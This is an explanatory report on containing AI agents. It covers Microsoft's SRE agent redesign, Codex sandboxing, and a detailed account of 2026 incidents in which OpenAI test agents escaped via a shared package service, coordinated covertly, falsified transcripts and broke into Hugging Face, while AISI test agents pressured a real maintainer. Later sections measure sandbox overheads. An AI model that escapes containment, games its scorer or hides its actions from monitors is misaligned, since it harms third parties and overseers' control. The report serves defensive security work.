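Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent finds and repairs faults in customers' cloud services ("SRE" stands for site reliability engineering). It may work on a fault with nobody watching. In August 2026 Microsoft described four incidents that led it to redesign the agent, none of which involved an attacker:

- When the agent's access token expired, it read the source code of the program controlling it, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to its own files.
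- The agent had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it sent the test image to a free text-recognition service on the internet.
- It found a password or key in a customer's code and included it in its report. It also kept a copy in its memory, with a reminder not to use it.
- Its instructions were to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third, but the agent remembered a similar case that had been safe and shut the machine down anyway.

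In Microsoft's original design, the agent's code ran on the same machine as the program enforcing its rules. The agent could read that program and might have changed it. Microsoft now keeps the agent's reasoning and its rules in a separate, trusted system, and runs the agent's commands and code in a microVM. Inside the microVM, the agent can install software and start processes freely, but it can't reach the rules, and the network blocks any destination the rules don't allow.

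The microVM holds only a placeholder credential. As in CoSAI's design, a proxy outside the microVM adds the real credential when a request leaves. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. If the agent has permission to update one code repository, the placeholder won't work for another repository on the same website. Anthropic's original list of domains couldn't allow access to one repository and block the other.

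These measures would have stopped the login and screenshot incidents, but the other two are harder to prevent. A secret can still reach the agent as ordinary text in a file it may read, so Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets before the text reaches the model. And when the agent shut down the virtual machine, it was using permissions it was supposed to have. Microsoft currently lets the agent read without asking, requires approval for every change and forbids it to delete anything.

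That rule brings back the risk of approval fatigue. Microsoft is therefore building a separate guard that assesses the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and sends only the doubtful cases to a person. Some protection would then depend on judgement instead of a fixed rule, as with Anthropic's classifier. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design.

The agent also serves whole teams, so someone with few permissions could ask it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. Before the agent starts reasoning, Microsoft limits its tools, memory and credentials according to the caller's role.

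Microsoft reports that it recently closed two gaps. An action blocked in one tool was still possible through another route, and an add-on tool could expand what it did after a customer had approved it. The company doesn't say how often either gap caused harm, or how often the agent misbehaved before and after the redesign.

Customers also need to check their settings. The August article describes a network that blocks everything by default, but Microsoft's documentation from June lists "Unrestricted" as the default network mode and recommends a stricter one for most production use. Microsoft's security overview from the same month includes an autonomous mode in which the agent uses its own identity directly, while the August article describes a design in which every change needs approval. The design may have changed between June and August, or the documents may describe different parts of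 it.

### OpenAI's Codex

Codex is the closest to Claude Code, but its sandbox is on by default. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the user's computer, but it can write only in the current project and temporary folders and has no network access. Even inside the project, it can't change its own settings folder or the project's version-control data, which should prevent it from loosening the rules for its next session.

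Codex can read so widely that it can often read credentials too. With the network off, it can't easily send them anywhere, but approving a connection removes much of that protection. Users can make particular files unreadable, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. The cloud version supplies secrets only while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts. The network is off by default in both versions, unlike in the research environment from which OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026.

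If Codex needs to go beyond the sandbox, it asks the user for approval. The user can choose to have a second AI agent review these requests instead. OpenAI uses this automatic review for its own staff, along with settings that employees can't override and a list of allowed domains.

Wiesen's first prototype of the Windows version changed the network settings that common tools use so that they pointed to an address that didn't work. Programs that ignored the settings could still connect, so Wiesen considered the protection only advisory. The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts and uses the system firewall to block network access from the offline account. Installing it requires an administrator's permission, which the prototype was designed to avoid.

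OpenAI tightened the sandbox again in August 2026. On Linux and Windows, Codex used to allow access to a file if it couldn't tell whether the rules permitted it. It now denies access in such cases, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*). OpenAI also removed an option that made Codex ask for approval before every change, even inside the sandbox. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now relies less on people approving routine steps.

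### Why the companies are hard to compare

Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's account as an exception. But each company chooses what to disclose, so one that reports more failures may only be more open. For example, OpenAI's descriptions of Codex mostly cover settings, but The Next Web reports that researchers escaped the sandboxes of Codex and two rival products in July 2026 without breaking the sandbox software itself.

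The companies also don't report a common failure rate. Anthropic's 93 percent is a share of prompts, its 84 percent is a reduction in prompts, and its 24 out of 25 comes from a single phishing message. Microsoft describes four incidents but doesn't give the number of sessions they came from. None of these figures is the probability that an agent will get past its boundary in a day's work.

The closest thing to a shared test is one that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models using the automatic classifier. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.8 percent of the time with automatic review and 19.0 percent with full access. Codex's controls therefore prevented about 69 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

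The comparison between the two companies is weak evidence about their sandboxes. Even without the classifier, only about 0.1 percent of attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so most of the gap came from the models themselves. Trajectory Labs also used its own connection to the browser, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI updated its automatic review soon afterwards. To get a useful failure rate, an independent group would have to attack the complete products with their default settings and try to break out of the sandbox.

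## The AI agent break-ins of 2026

Products such as Codex run with safety filters and instructions to stay within bounds. To find out how much damage a model could do, a company has to test it without these safeguards, so the sandbox and network rules have to contain whatever the model tries. OpenAI was running such a test in July 2026, on the ExploitGym benchmark, when its agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release and had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, played a smaller part.

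Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some ExploitGym tasks seem impossible because nobody can exploit the assigned flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

### A package service that every agent could reach

Each test run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Some runs needed to install software packages, but OpenAI did not want them to contact public package sites. Instead, it gave them Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted inside the research environment. Artifactory fetched packages from the internet for the agents, and many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

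The trouble started in training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task with links to files on the internet, which it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, used Artifactory to leave a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The credential the agents used to install packages also let them write files, so they did not have to exploit a flaw.

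Agents also soon found flaws in Artifactory. On 26 May they exploited one to make Artifactory send requests to outside addresses for them. On 26 June they exploited another, in how the service renewed access tokens, to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. They kept that access until 4 July, when their own traffic overloaded the service. OpenAI then took it offline, withdrew the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable paths and rebuilt the service.

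The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day, but one succeeded just after midnight on 8 July. Later on 8 July, agents set up a new message board by encoding messages in directory names. Greenblatt, who investigated the incident with two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages to do this, because Artifactory does not separate its users' activity. Reducing each agent's permissions could not have closed this channel without also stopping the agents from installing packages. To close it, OpenAI would have had to give each run its own package service or provide no package service at all.

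On 9 July two agents separately gained root in the virtual machine around their sandboxes. The second then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. Root access evidently did not give the agent control of the network rules. But those rules allowed it to contact Artifactory, so it exploited that service again and reached the internet through it.

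The shared service could also have spread code. An agent replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with its own, so any run that requested the trusted image would have received the agent's version. OpenAI found no evidence that any run received it. If one had, the agent's code would have started inside another container without attacking that container's isolation.

### From one worker to several clusters

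On 10 July an agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Agents could use the credentials to upload datasets to the site. Hugging Face's dataset workers, much like the file-handling worker described earlier, open whatever users upload. Early on Saturday 11 July, a malicious dataset made a worker return some of its own files, including credentials. At 16:07 UTC another malicious dataset made a worker run an agent's command. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

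The agents' next steps closely matched the earlier list of what an attacker can do under Kubernetes' default settings. The workers could contact the cloud provider's metadata service, which handed out temporary credentials for the machine. A worker also held a service account token, which an agent used to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. The agent then used that secret to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster, not to all 54, and in one place describes that access as read-only. Even so, a program that processes datasets should not need such a secret.

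Another agent, running GPT-5.6, got less far from a similar foothold. It took over a different worker and obtained that machine's temporary credential, which let it read information about the machine and its Pod. Kubernetes denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. This is the closest the incident comes to comparing a broad credential with a narrow one, but the comparison is loose because the two agents used different models and may not have tried equally hard.

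Agents gained root on at least one machine by entering a privileged workload already running there. In a separate, connected cluster, they created a privileged Pod with access to the host's files. An admission rule of the kind NSA and CISA recommend would have rejected that Pod. According to OpenAI, the agents went from first running code in a single worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

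Egress control would have been difficult to apply here because the agents sent their commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. A program on each compromised worker checked the dataset every five seconds. The workers presumably needed to reach Hugging Face's own datasets to do their job, and a rule that allowed this would also have let the commands through.

The agents also took a key to Hugging Face's private network. They used it to connect an outside machine, a customer's container at the cloud computing company Modal, where agents had already gained root. This got them past the network rules protecting Hugging Face's source code, and they downloaded four private repositories. Modal says its platform's isolation held. The agents had little reason to attack the platform, since the container could already reach the internet.

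Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models, and it verified that its published software was clean.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 on the busiest day, 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds on average. Most of the actions failed, Hugging Face told Fortune (2026), but together they gave the agents a way through. Failure did little to hinder the agents, as with the Morris worm, but it left thousands of records that a detector could have used.

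### The boundaries one by one

| Boundary | Intended limit | What happened | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between test runs at OpenAI | Agents work in isolation | About 1,200 exchanged messages through the package service | Missing: separation between the service's users |
| Sandbox to the virtual machine around it | Code stays in the sandbox | Two agents gained root in the virtual machine | Failed |
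| Research environment to the internet, directly | No outside connections | The network controls refused the attempt | Held |
| Research environment to the internet, through the package service | Package downloads only | Flaws let agents relay other requests | Missing: an independent limit on where the service could connect |
| Package service user to administrator | Agents only install packages | A token flaw gave administrator access in June. After the repair, agents needed a different flaw, which they exploited on 13 July. | Failed twice |
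| Uploaded dataset to Hugging Face worker | The worker reads data and runs none of it | Flaws in dataset processing exposed files and ran commands | Failed |
| Hugging Face worker to cluster management | The worker only processes datasets | Its token opened a secret that listed about 54 destinations | Missing: a narrow role for the service account |
| Another worker to the rest of its cluster | The credential covers one machine | Kubernetes refused wider access | Held |
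| Outside machine to Hugging Face's private network | Company machines only | A stolen key admitted a machine at Modal | Missing: a key restricted to approved machines |
| Customer's container to Modal's platform | The customer's code stays inside | Agents had root in the container but did not get out | Held |
| Package service container to its host, 19 July | The service stays in its container | A publicly known kernel flaw gave agents root on the host | Missing: a patch |

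The three controls that held each blocked a specific action, but none changed the outcome much. Agents reached the internet despite the outbound rule and gained wider access at Hugging Face through another worker's token. The path to Hugging Face also depended on several controls being missing. For instance, a separate package service for each run would have stopped the agents from sharing stolen credentials there, though a single agent might still have exploited the service to reach the internet.

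### Three warnings and an alert about something else

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The team did nothing about it, according to Johns Hopkins cryptographer Green (2026) in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network for open services. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and noticed that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The staff on call still advised that the test did not have to stop, two weeks before agents first ran code at Hugging Face. The responders may have been reassured because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, and scanning a network looks like part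 of that work. A coding agent's ordinary activity can resemble an intruder's, and a hacking test makes the two especially hard to tell apart.

The outage on 4 July led to a fuller investigation. Responders found an unauthorised administrator-level user and plugins that could run commands, but OpenAI acknowledges that the incident response leaders did not understand why the message board mattered. Tests resumed on 7 July.

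The alert that stopped the tests came on 19 July, six days after the agents' last known activity at Hugging Face, and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. The monitoring tool reported unusual requests involving Artifactory's accounts at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store, gained root on the machine beneath an Artifactory container, and attached a copy of a machine's disk to a Pod they had created. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Green notes that the kernel flaw the agents exploited was weeks old and that OpenAI had rebuilt the server after the July outage without patching it.

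That day, agents running another internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the cache anyone could read. They used it to make themselves administrators again. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) blames the cleanup after the first compromise for leaving this material in place. But OpenAI dates the theft of Artifactory's signing key to 13 July, a week after that cleanup, so the material probably came from an attack that OpenAI had not yet noticed.

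OpenAI still did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' saved files and asked the company to revoke them. It learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes this detail from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several signals together revealed the attack. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that this had happened "earlier this week", so detection probably came after most of the weekend's lateral movement. It has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

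Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log and reconstruct the attack, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the log was full of real attack commands and their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems.

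OpenAI now has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI tested the claim after it knew what to look for. The warning would also have been shorter than the two weeks that the June alert gave.

### What OpenAI repaired

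On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and required a microVM for every workload in the affected research environment. It initially denied all these workloads outbound access. It also cut their access to Artifactory and later removed the service from the environment. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model.

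Removing Artifactory addressed the incident most directly, because the service had carried the messages and been the main route to the internet. The microVMs make it harder for an agent to take over the machine beneath its sandbox, but an agent in a microVM could still have left messages in the same cache.

A virtual machine may not be enough to contain an AI agent. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which the model GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester was struck by how often the model succeeded and concluded that such machines have too much attack surface, since even a display adds to it. MicroVMs leave out most simulated devices, so the result does not apply directly to them. The test is still a good reason to keep a second boundary outside the virtual machine.

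OpenAI's longer plan includes such a boundary. High-risk workloads get two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. They are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, and a compromised service should not be able to change its own network rules. OpenAI is also adding sensors on the host machines and tripwires that no legitimate program should touch. When its monitor raises a serious alert, OpenAI expects responders to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have required the responders of 27 June to stop the test unless they could disprove the alert.

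In August OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links the pause to the incident and to signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability.

These measures did not close every route. Green recounts that in September OpenAI caught an agent using domain name (DNS) lookups to communicate with an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused further reinforcement learning of its latest internal model. Check Point had found the same type of gap in ChatGPT's code environment earlier in the year.

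OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly, which could find a forgotten channel like the name lookups before an agent does. It is also building a way to find and stop every test of a given type at once. Faster tools would not have helped responders decide sooner on 19 July, when five and a half hours passed before they began stopping anything.

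### Tests with internet access

In the OpenAI case, the agents had to get past a network boundary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking tests that month without one, giving its agents internet access. AISI had also switched off the models' safety filters, as it often does to measure what a model can do. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents attacked real people and organisations while trying to solve the challenge.

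AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, according to its account in Cyber Daily. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and set up fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI knows of no harm that resulted.

Only the maintainer's judgement stopped that attack, since no technical control prevented the agent from creating accounts or contacting strangers. A rule that allowed connections only to the challenge's own machines would have blocked it, provided the challenge needed no other connections. AISI detected the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began examining the agent's actions within minutes and then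 stopped all related tests. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI, though the activity had begun up to three days before it was detected.

In a technical paper that Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Unlike instructions, a network boundary does not depend on the model's understanding. Instructions can still help, though. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the system prompt and surrounding software from ChatGPT reduced its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

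But even a hundredfold reduction leaves a risk when a company runs thousands of agents, so OpenAI still needs the network rules. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. If a better prompt had cut that number a hundredfold, about seven would have remained, and one agent that finds a way out can share it with the rest. This calculation is only illustrative, because many of the 700 joined an attack that others had started.

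iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls to future tests. AISI has also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour. Green mentions that Anthropic discovered comparable incidents of its own in cybersecurity tests, and that Google's Gemini attacked some websites. Because several organisations were affected in one summer, the mistakes look more like a common habit of treating a hacking test as an exercise than like one company's carelessness.

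### What the investigators could check

Greenblatt and the METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

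The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation focused on the week before and during the attack, so it does not confirm OpenAI's account of the May incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the repairs. OpenAI is the main source for all three.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records. A sensor in the kernel would have recorded the program that actually ran, unless an agent with root had interfered with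 the sensor.

The two investigations also differ on the motive. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions on Hugging Face. Greenblatt concludes that they were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. Within four hours they had a general way to produce the secret that proves success, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it, as the original ExploitGym did. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without attacking anyone. A defender could hardly have predicted from the task that Hugging Face would become a target.

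More thorough access might settle some of this. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators allowed to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data. It also suggests retraining models without parts of that data to see which parts cause the behaviour. Researchers could test containment in a similar way, by rerunning the agents in a copy of the environment and restoring one control at a time. Nobody has published such an experiment. Without one, the case shows that agents got through a particular set of boundaries and supports reasonable guesses about which missing control mattered most, but it does not establish the probability that any one control would have stopped them.

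The reports do not give a general failure rate for containment. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most never appeared on the main message board. Some of those may have tried to get past the boundaries and given up, while others may have solved their tasks as intended. Companies that ran similar tests without an incident have had little reason to report them.

### Ordinary mistakes and shared text

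Horatau, a security engineer, regards the incident as an ordinary failure to separate systems. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another, then gave them all a shared service with internet access. Many runs used the same credential, so Artifactory could not distinguish between them. Browser makers have long assumed that attackers will sometimes escape a sandbox, so they build further defences around it. Horatau argues that OpenAI did not make that assumption, even though it was testing models trained to find and exploit flaws. In Horatau's view, much of the apparent evidence of the models' ability is partly a product of a badly designed environment.

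The table supports much of this. Using the message board required no flaw, the worker's token had excessive permissions, and the kernel flaw used on 19 July already had a patch. Engineers have known for years how to fix each of these problems. OpenAI concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain as important as ever.

Horatau's explanation accounts less well for the flaws in Artifactory. Several were previously unknown, so OpenAI could not have patched them, and agents found another way after each repair. A better design would have needed fewer repairs. But Hugging Face had less than a day to notice its mistakes, while a company that makes the same mistakes and faces a slower attacker may have months. The investigators also found that agents working together achieved results they could not have achieved alone. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting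 harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Green worries about instructions passed between agents, which a sandbox does not normally control. Agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared cache, and these changed what the recipients did. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), compares this to the two halves of a worm: a message that takes over an agent, and an agent that carries the message to the next one. Personal assistants that read email, chat messages and shared documents could spread such a message among people who have never met. Researchers at OpenAI have shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, though Green knows of no case outside the laboratory.

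A worm of the kind Green describes would only need an assistant to read its text, whereas the Morris worm had to run its own code on each machine it infected. Neither a system call filter nor a microVM would detect the attack, because the assistant is supposed to read and send messages.

The July incident provides some evidence that agents strongly influence one another. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. The investigators examined 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group.

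However, these agents were unusually easy to recruit. They ran on related models, many had the same impossible problem, and they went looking for help. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool and found that some had learned during training to improvise other channels. An assistant that receives a stranger's email has no comparable reason to cooperate.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If an agent that obeys a message passes it to n others, and each of those obeys with probability p, the message keeps spreading only if

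np > 1.

In the Anthropic test described earlier, a single planted instruction worked on Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1 percent of the time. At that rate, each compromised agent would have to pass the instruction to more than 1,000 others for it to keep spreading. At a 5 percent success rate, the threshold would be 20, which an assistant with access to an address book could easily exceed. A shared store makes it much easier to reach many agents, because one message stays there for every later visitor. More than 50 agents found the July message board within a few hours of its first message.

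Green's argument is therefore compatible with Horatau's. Giving each run its own cache would have removed this channel, and companies can do the same wherever agents don't need to share data. But an agent whose job is to handle other people's messages needs an open channel, so defenders have to rely on limits such as those in SEAgent, which blocks sensitive actions after an agent has read outside text, and on models that ignore instructions from strangers. OpenAI plans to train its models to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels.

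## What the defences cost

Most of these restrictions add overhead. Giving each of OpenAI's test runs its own package service, for instance, would have taken memory, start-up time and maintenance work. The overhead depends so heavily on what the restricted program does that a percentage means little without the workload and baseline used to measure it.

### System call filters

A typical seccomp filter is a long list of comparisons, and running it at every system call takes time. In *Draco* (2020), Skarlatos, Chen and colleagues measured the delay in Docker containers. They ran eight ordinary programs, including web servers and databases, and a set of small tests that mostly exercise the kernel. The baseline was the same container with seccomp off.

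| Filter | Added time, ordinary programs | Added time, small tests |
|---|---|---|
| Docker's default | 5% | 12% |
| Only the calls the program uses | 4% | 9% |
| The same, plus permitted argument values | 14% | 25% |
| The previous filter applied twice, to imitate stricter rules | 21% | 42% |

A filter tailored to the program was slightly faster than Docker's default because it was shorter. Most of the overhead came from checking arguments, since one call can have several arguments, each with many permitted values.

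Just 20 system calls made up 86 percent of those the ordinary programs made. A filter always returns the same result for the same call with the same arguments, so Skarlatos and colleagues had the kernel store approved calls and skip the filter when they were repeated. This reduced the overhead of full argument checks on ordinary programs from 14 to 10 percent. In a simulation of a processor with built-in storage for approved calls, the overhead was within 1 percent.

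Linux has had a simpler version of this cache since kernel 5.11. When a process installs a filter, the kernel works out which system calls the filter always allows, whatever their arguments, and stops running the filter for those. Gaidis and colleagues measured ordinary filters on a later kernel and found overheads of at most 0.44 percent for jobs that mostly compute and about 1.1 percent for busy web servers and databases. Their programs and machines differed from those in the 2020 study, so the cache may not explain the whole improvement.

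In their tests, the cache also made filters 42 to 363 percent slower to install. This delay matters only for programs that finish almost immediately. When Gaidis and colleagues swapped filters each time a new program started and checked each filter's signature, some shell scripts that run for a few milliseconds slowed by up to 7.8 percent.

gVisor's developers found out what its own seccomp filter cost by removing it. In *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (2024) they describe timing the build of a C++ code library with the normal filter and again with one that approves everything. The rules accounted for up to 3.4 seconds, or 3.6 percent of the build. That was about 15 percent of the time gVisor added in total, which implies that gVisor lengthened a build of roughly 70 seconds by about 23. After some months of work, the gVisor team had removed 29 percent of the filter's cost, which made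 the whole build about 1 percent faster.

### One filter, two jobs

Jia and colleagues timed one of the simplest system calls, which only returns a process number. On a 3.6 GHz processor, the call took 244 clock cycles without a filter. An ordinary filter added 249 cycles, or only 53 with the kernel's cache. Having a separate program outside the kernel make the decision added about 14,800 cycles, because the processor had to switch to that program and back.

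Suppose a job makes n system calls in each second of unfiltered running time, the filter adds c cycles to each call, and the processor runs at f cycles a second. Then

overhead = nc / f.

Take one job that mostly computes and makes 1,000 calls a second, and another that answers tiny requests and makes a million.

| Check | Job that mostly computes | Job with many calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter | 0.007% | 6.9% |
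| Filter with the kernel's cache | 0.0015% | 1.5% |
| Separate checking program | 0.4% | 411% |

The ordinary filter doubles the time the trivial call takes, slows the second job by 7 percent and has no noticeable effect on the first. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures. The separate checker's overhead would be acceptable for the first job but far too high for the second. Jia and colleagues tested such a checker on six real servers, and throughput fell by 32 to 65 percent.

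By the same arithmetic, one well-chosen argument check can use very little processor time. Blocking Copy Fail, for example, means checking the type of each socket a program opens. The cache can then no longer skip the filter for that call, which adds about 200 cycles each time. A server that opened 10,000 sockets a second would lose about 0.05 percent of its processor time.

Skarlatos and colleagues measured a 14 percent overhead because they checked the arguments of every system call. They say this overhead is why the filters people use check few arguments. Docker's default filter checked only seven values when they examined it. A defender can check more than seven values without checking every argument.

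### gVisor

gVisor costs more than a filter because it handles each system call in its own code, and some calls need help from outside the sandbox. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, compared it with ordinary Docker containers. A simple call that gVisor could answer alone took 2.2 times as long. Opening and closing a file outside the sandbox took 216 times as long, or 518 microseconds instead of 2.4.

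Opening a file in gVisor took about half a millisecond longer because the request had to go through a helper process, as the designers did not trust gVisor's main process to open files itself. The delay is negligible for a program that opens one large file, but it adds up to about five seconds for a program that opens 10,000 small ones. Python programs open many files as they load their libraries, and Young and colleagues found that loading a library usually took two to four times as long. Downloading a one-gigabyte file was about 2.8 times slower because of gVisor's own networking code.

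These figures are old, and gVisor has since changed how it handles files. *Rootfs Overlay* (Ranjan, 2023) describes keeping a container's temporary changes inside the sandbox, where the helper isn't needed. This cut the running time of an artificial test that only created and altered files from 263 seconds to 3, and halved the time gVisor added to a real software build.

A second change made gVisor faster but loosened its sandbox. Ranjan (2023), in *Faster filesystem access with Directfs*, explains that gVisor's main process can now open the container's files itself. Looking up a file's details became more than twice as fast, and a set of realistic jobs took 12 percent less time. To allow this, gVisor had to stop blocking the process's file-opening calls and give it Linux capabilities that override ordinary file permissions. Ranjan says that this does not compromise security, because Linux's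 own isolation now keeps the process away from the host's files. However, an attacker who took over gVisor would face fewer obstacles that don't depend on the host's kernel.

gVisor doesn't slow down pure calculation, because the program's instructions run directly on the processor, as its *Performance Guide* explains. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), which presents a rival system called Edera, found gVisor and Docker equally fast at checking prime numbers. On a simple web server test, however, gVisor took 220 milliseconds and Docker took 15. These results come from a competitor with a reason to show gVisor at its worst, but gVisor's own guide also describes serving small web pages as a weak spot.

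AI agents are a much better fit for gVisor, since they spend most of their time waiting for a model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in a healthcare setting, opening a network connection under gVisor took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files in sequence was 20 to 40 percent slower, but this hardly affected response times because the model didn't have to wait for the files.

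### MicroVMs

Amazon's designers report in *Firecracker* that a microVM adds less than 5 MB of memory and starts running an application's code within 125 milliseconds. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the start time applies to a minimal kernel with very few simulated devices, running directly on a physical server.

*Goldilocks Isolation* timed the whole process of starting a container, with the software already downloaded. Docker took 0.57 seconds, gVisor 0.68, Kata Containers 1.9 and Firecracker 2.4. How much this delay matters depends on how long the sandbox runs. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs need too much setup for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. Firecracker would take 48 times as long to start as that script takes to run, but it would add less than 0.3 percent to the running time of a 15-minute sandbox. A company can also start virtual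 machines before anyone needs them, which avoids the delay but uses memory while they sit idle.

Loading software into a fresh sandbox may take longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (2026) measured how long a fresh sandbox took to load the Python packages that an agent's code needed, from an image that already contained them. Loading took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds, and more than half of that time was spent translating the packages into the form that Python runs. Each new disposable sandbox repeats this work unless the operator saves a copy of the loaded state.

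Memory is a larger expense than processor time. *Tide* (2026) explains that companies hosting agents usually give each agent its own microVM because one machine serves many customers. *TideSand* (2026) shows that an agent's sandbox uses the processor in short bursts, but the sandbox keeps its memory while it waits for the model. Operators can therefore share processors among far more sandboxes than the processors could run at once, but they can't share memory as freely.

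*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests agents. One machine has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. The four-to-one ratio only roughly indicates how much the stronger isolation of microVMs reduces capacity, because the two kinds of sandbox do different work and neither number is a hard limit.

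DeepSeek's machines average about 1.6 terabytes of memory, or 2 GB for each of 800 microVMs. Firecracker itself uses 5 MB per microVM, a quarter of a percent of that 2 GB. Most of the waste comes from the separate kernel in each microVM. The host caches recently read files in memory, and each guest kernel caches the same files again. A guest also holds on to memory its programs have finished with, because by default it doesn't signal to the host that the memory is free.

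DeepSeek reduced the memory that microVMs use by letting them share the host's copy of read-only files. It also made guests discard file data they hadn't used recently and report the free memory to the host, which reduced memory use by 21 percent in a test. The main drawback of Chrome's site isolation is also higher memory use.

### An agent's whole task

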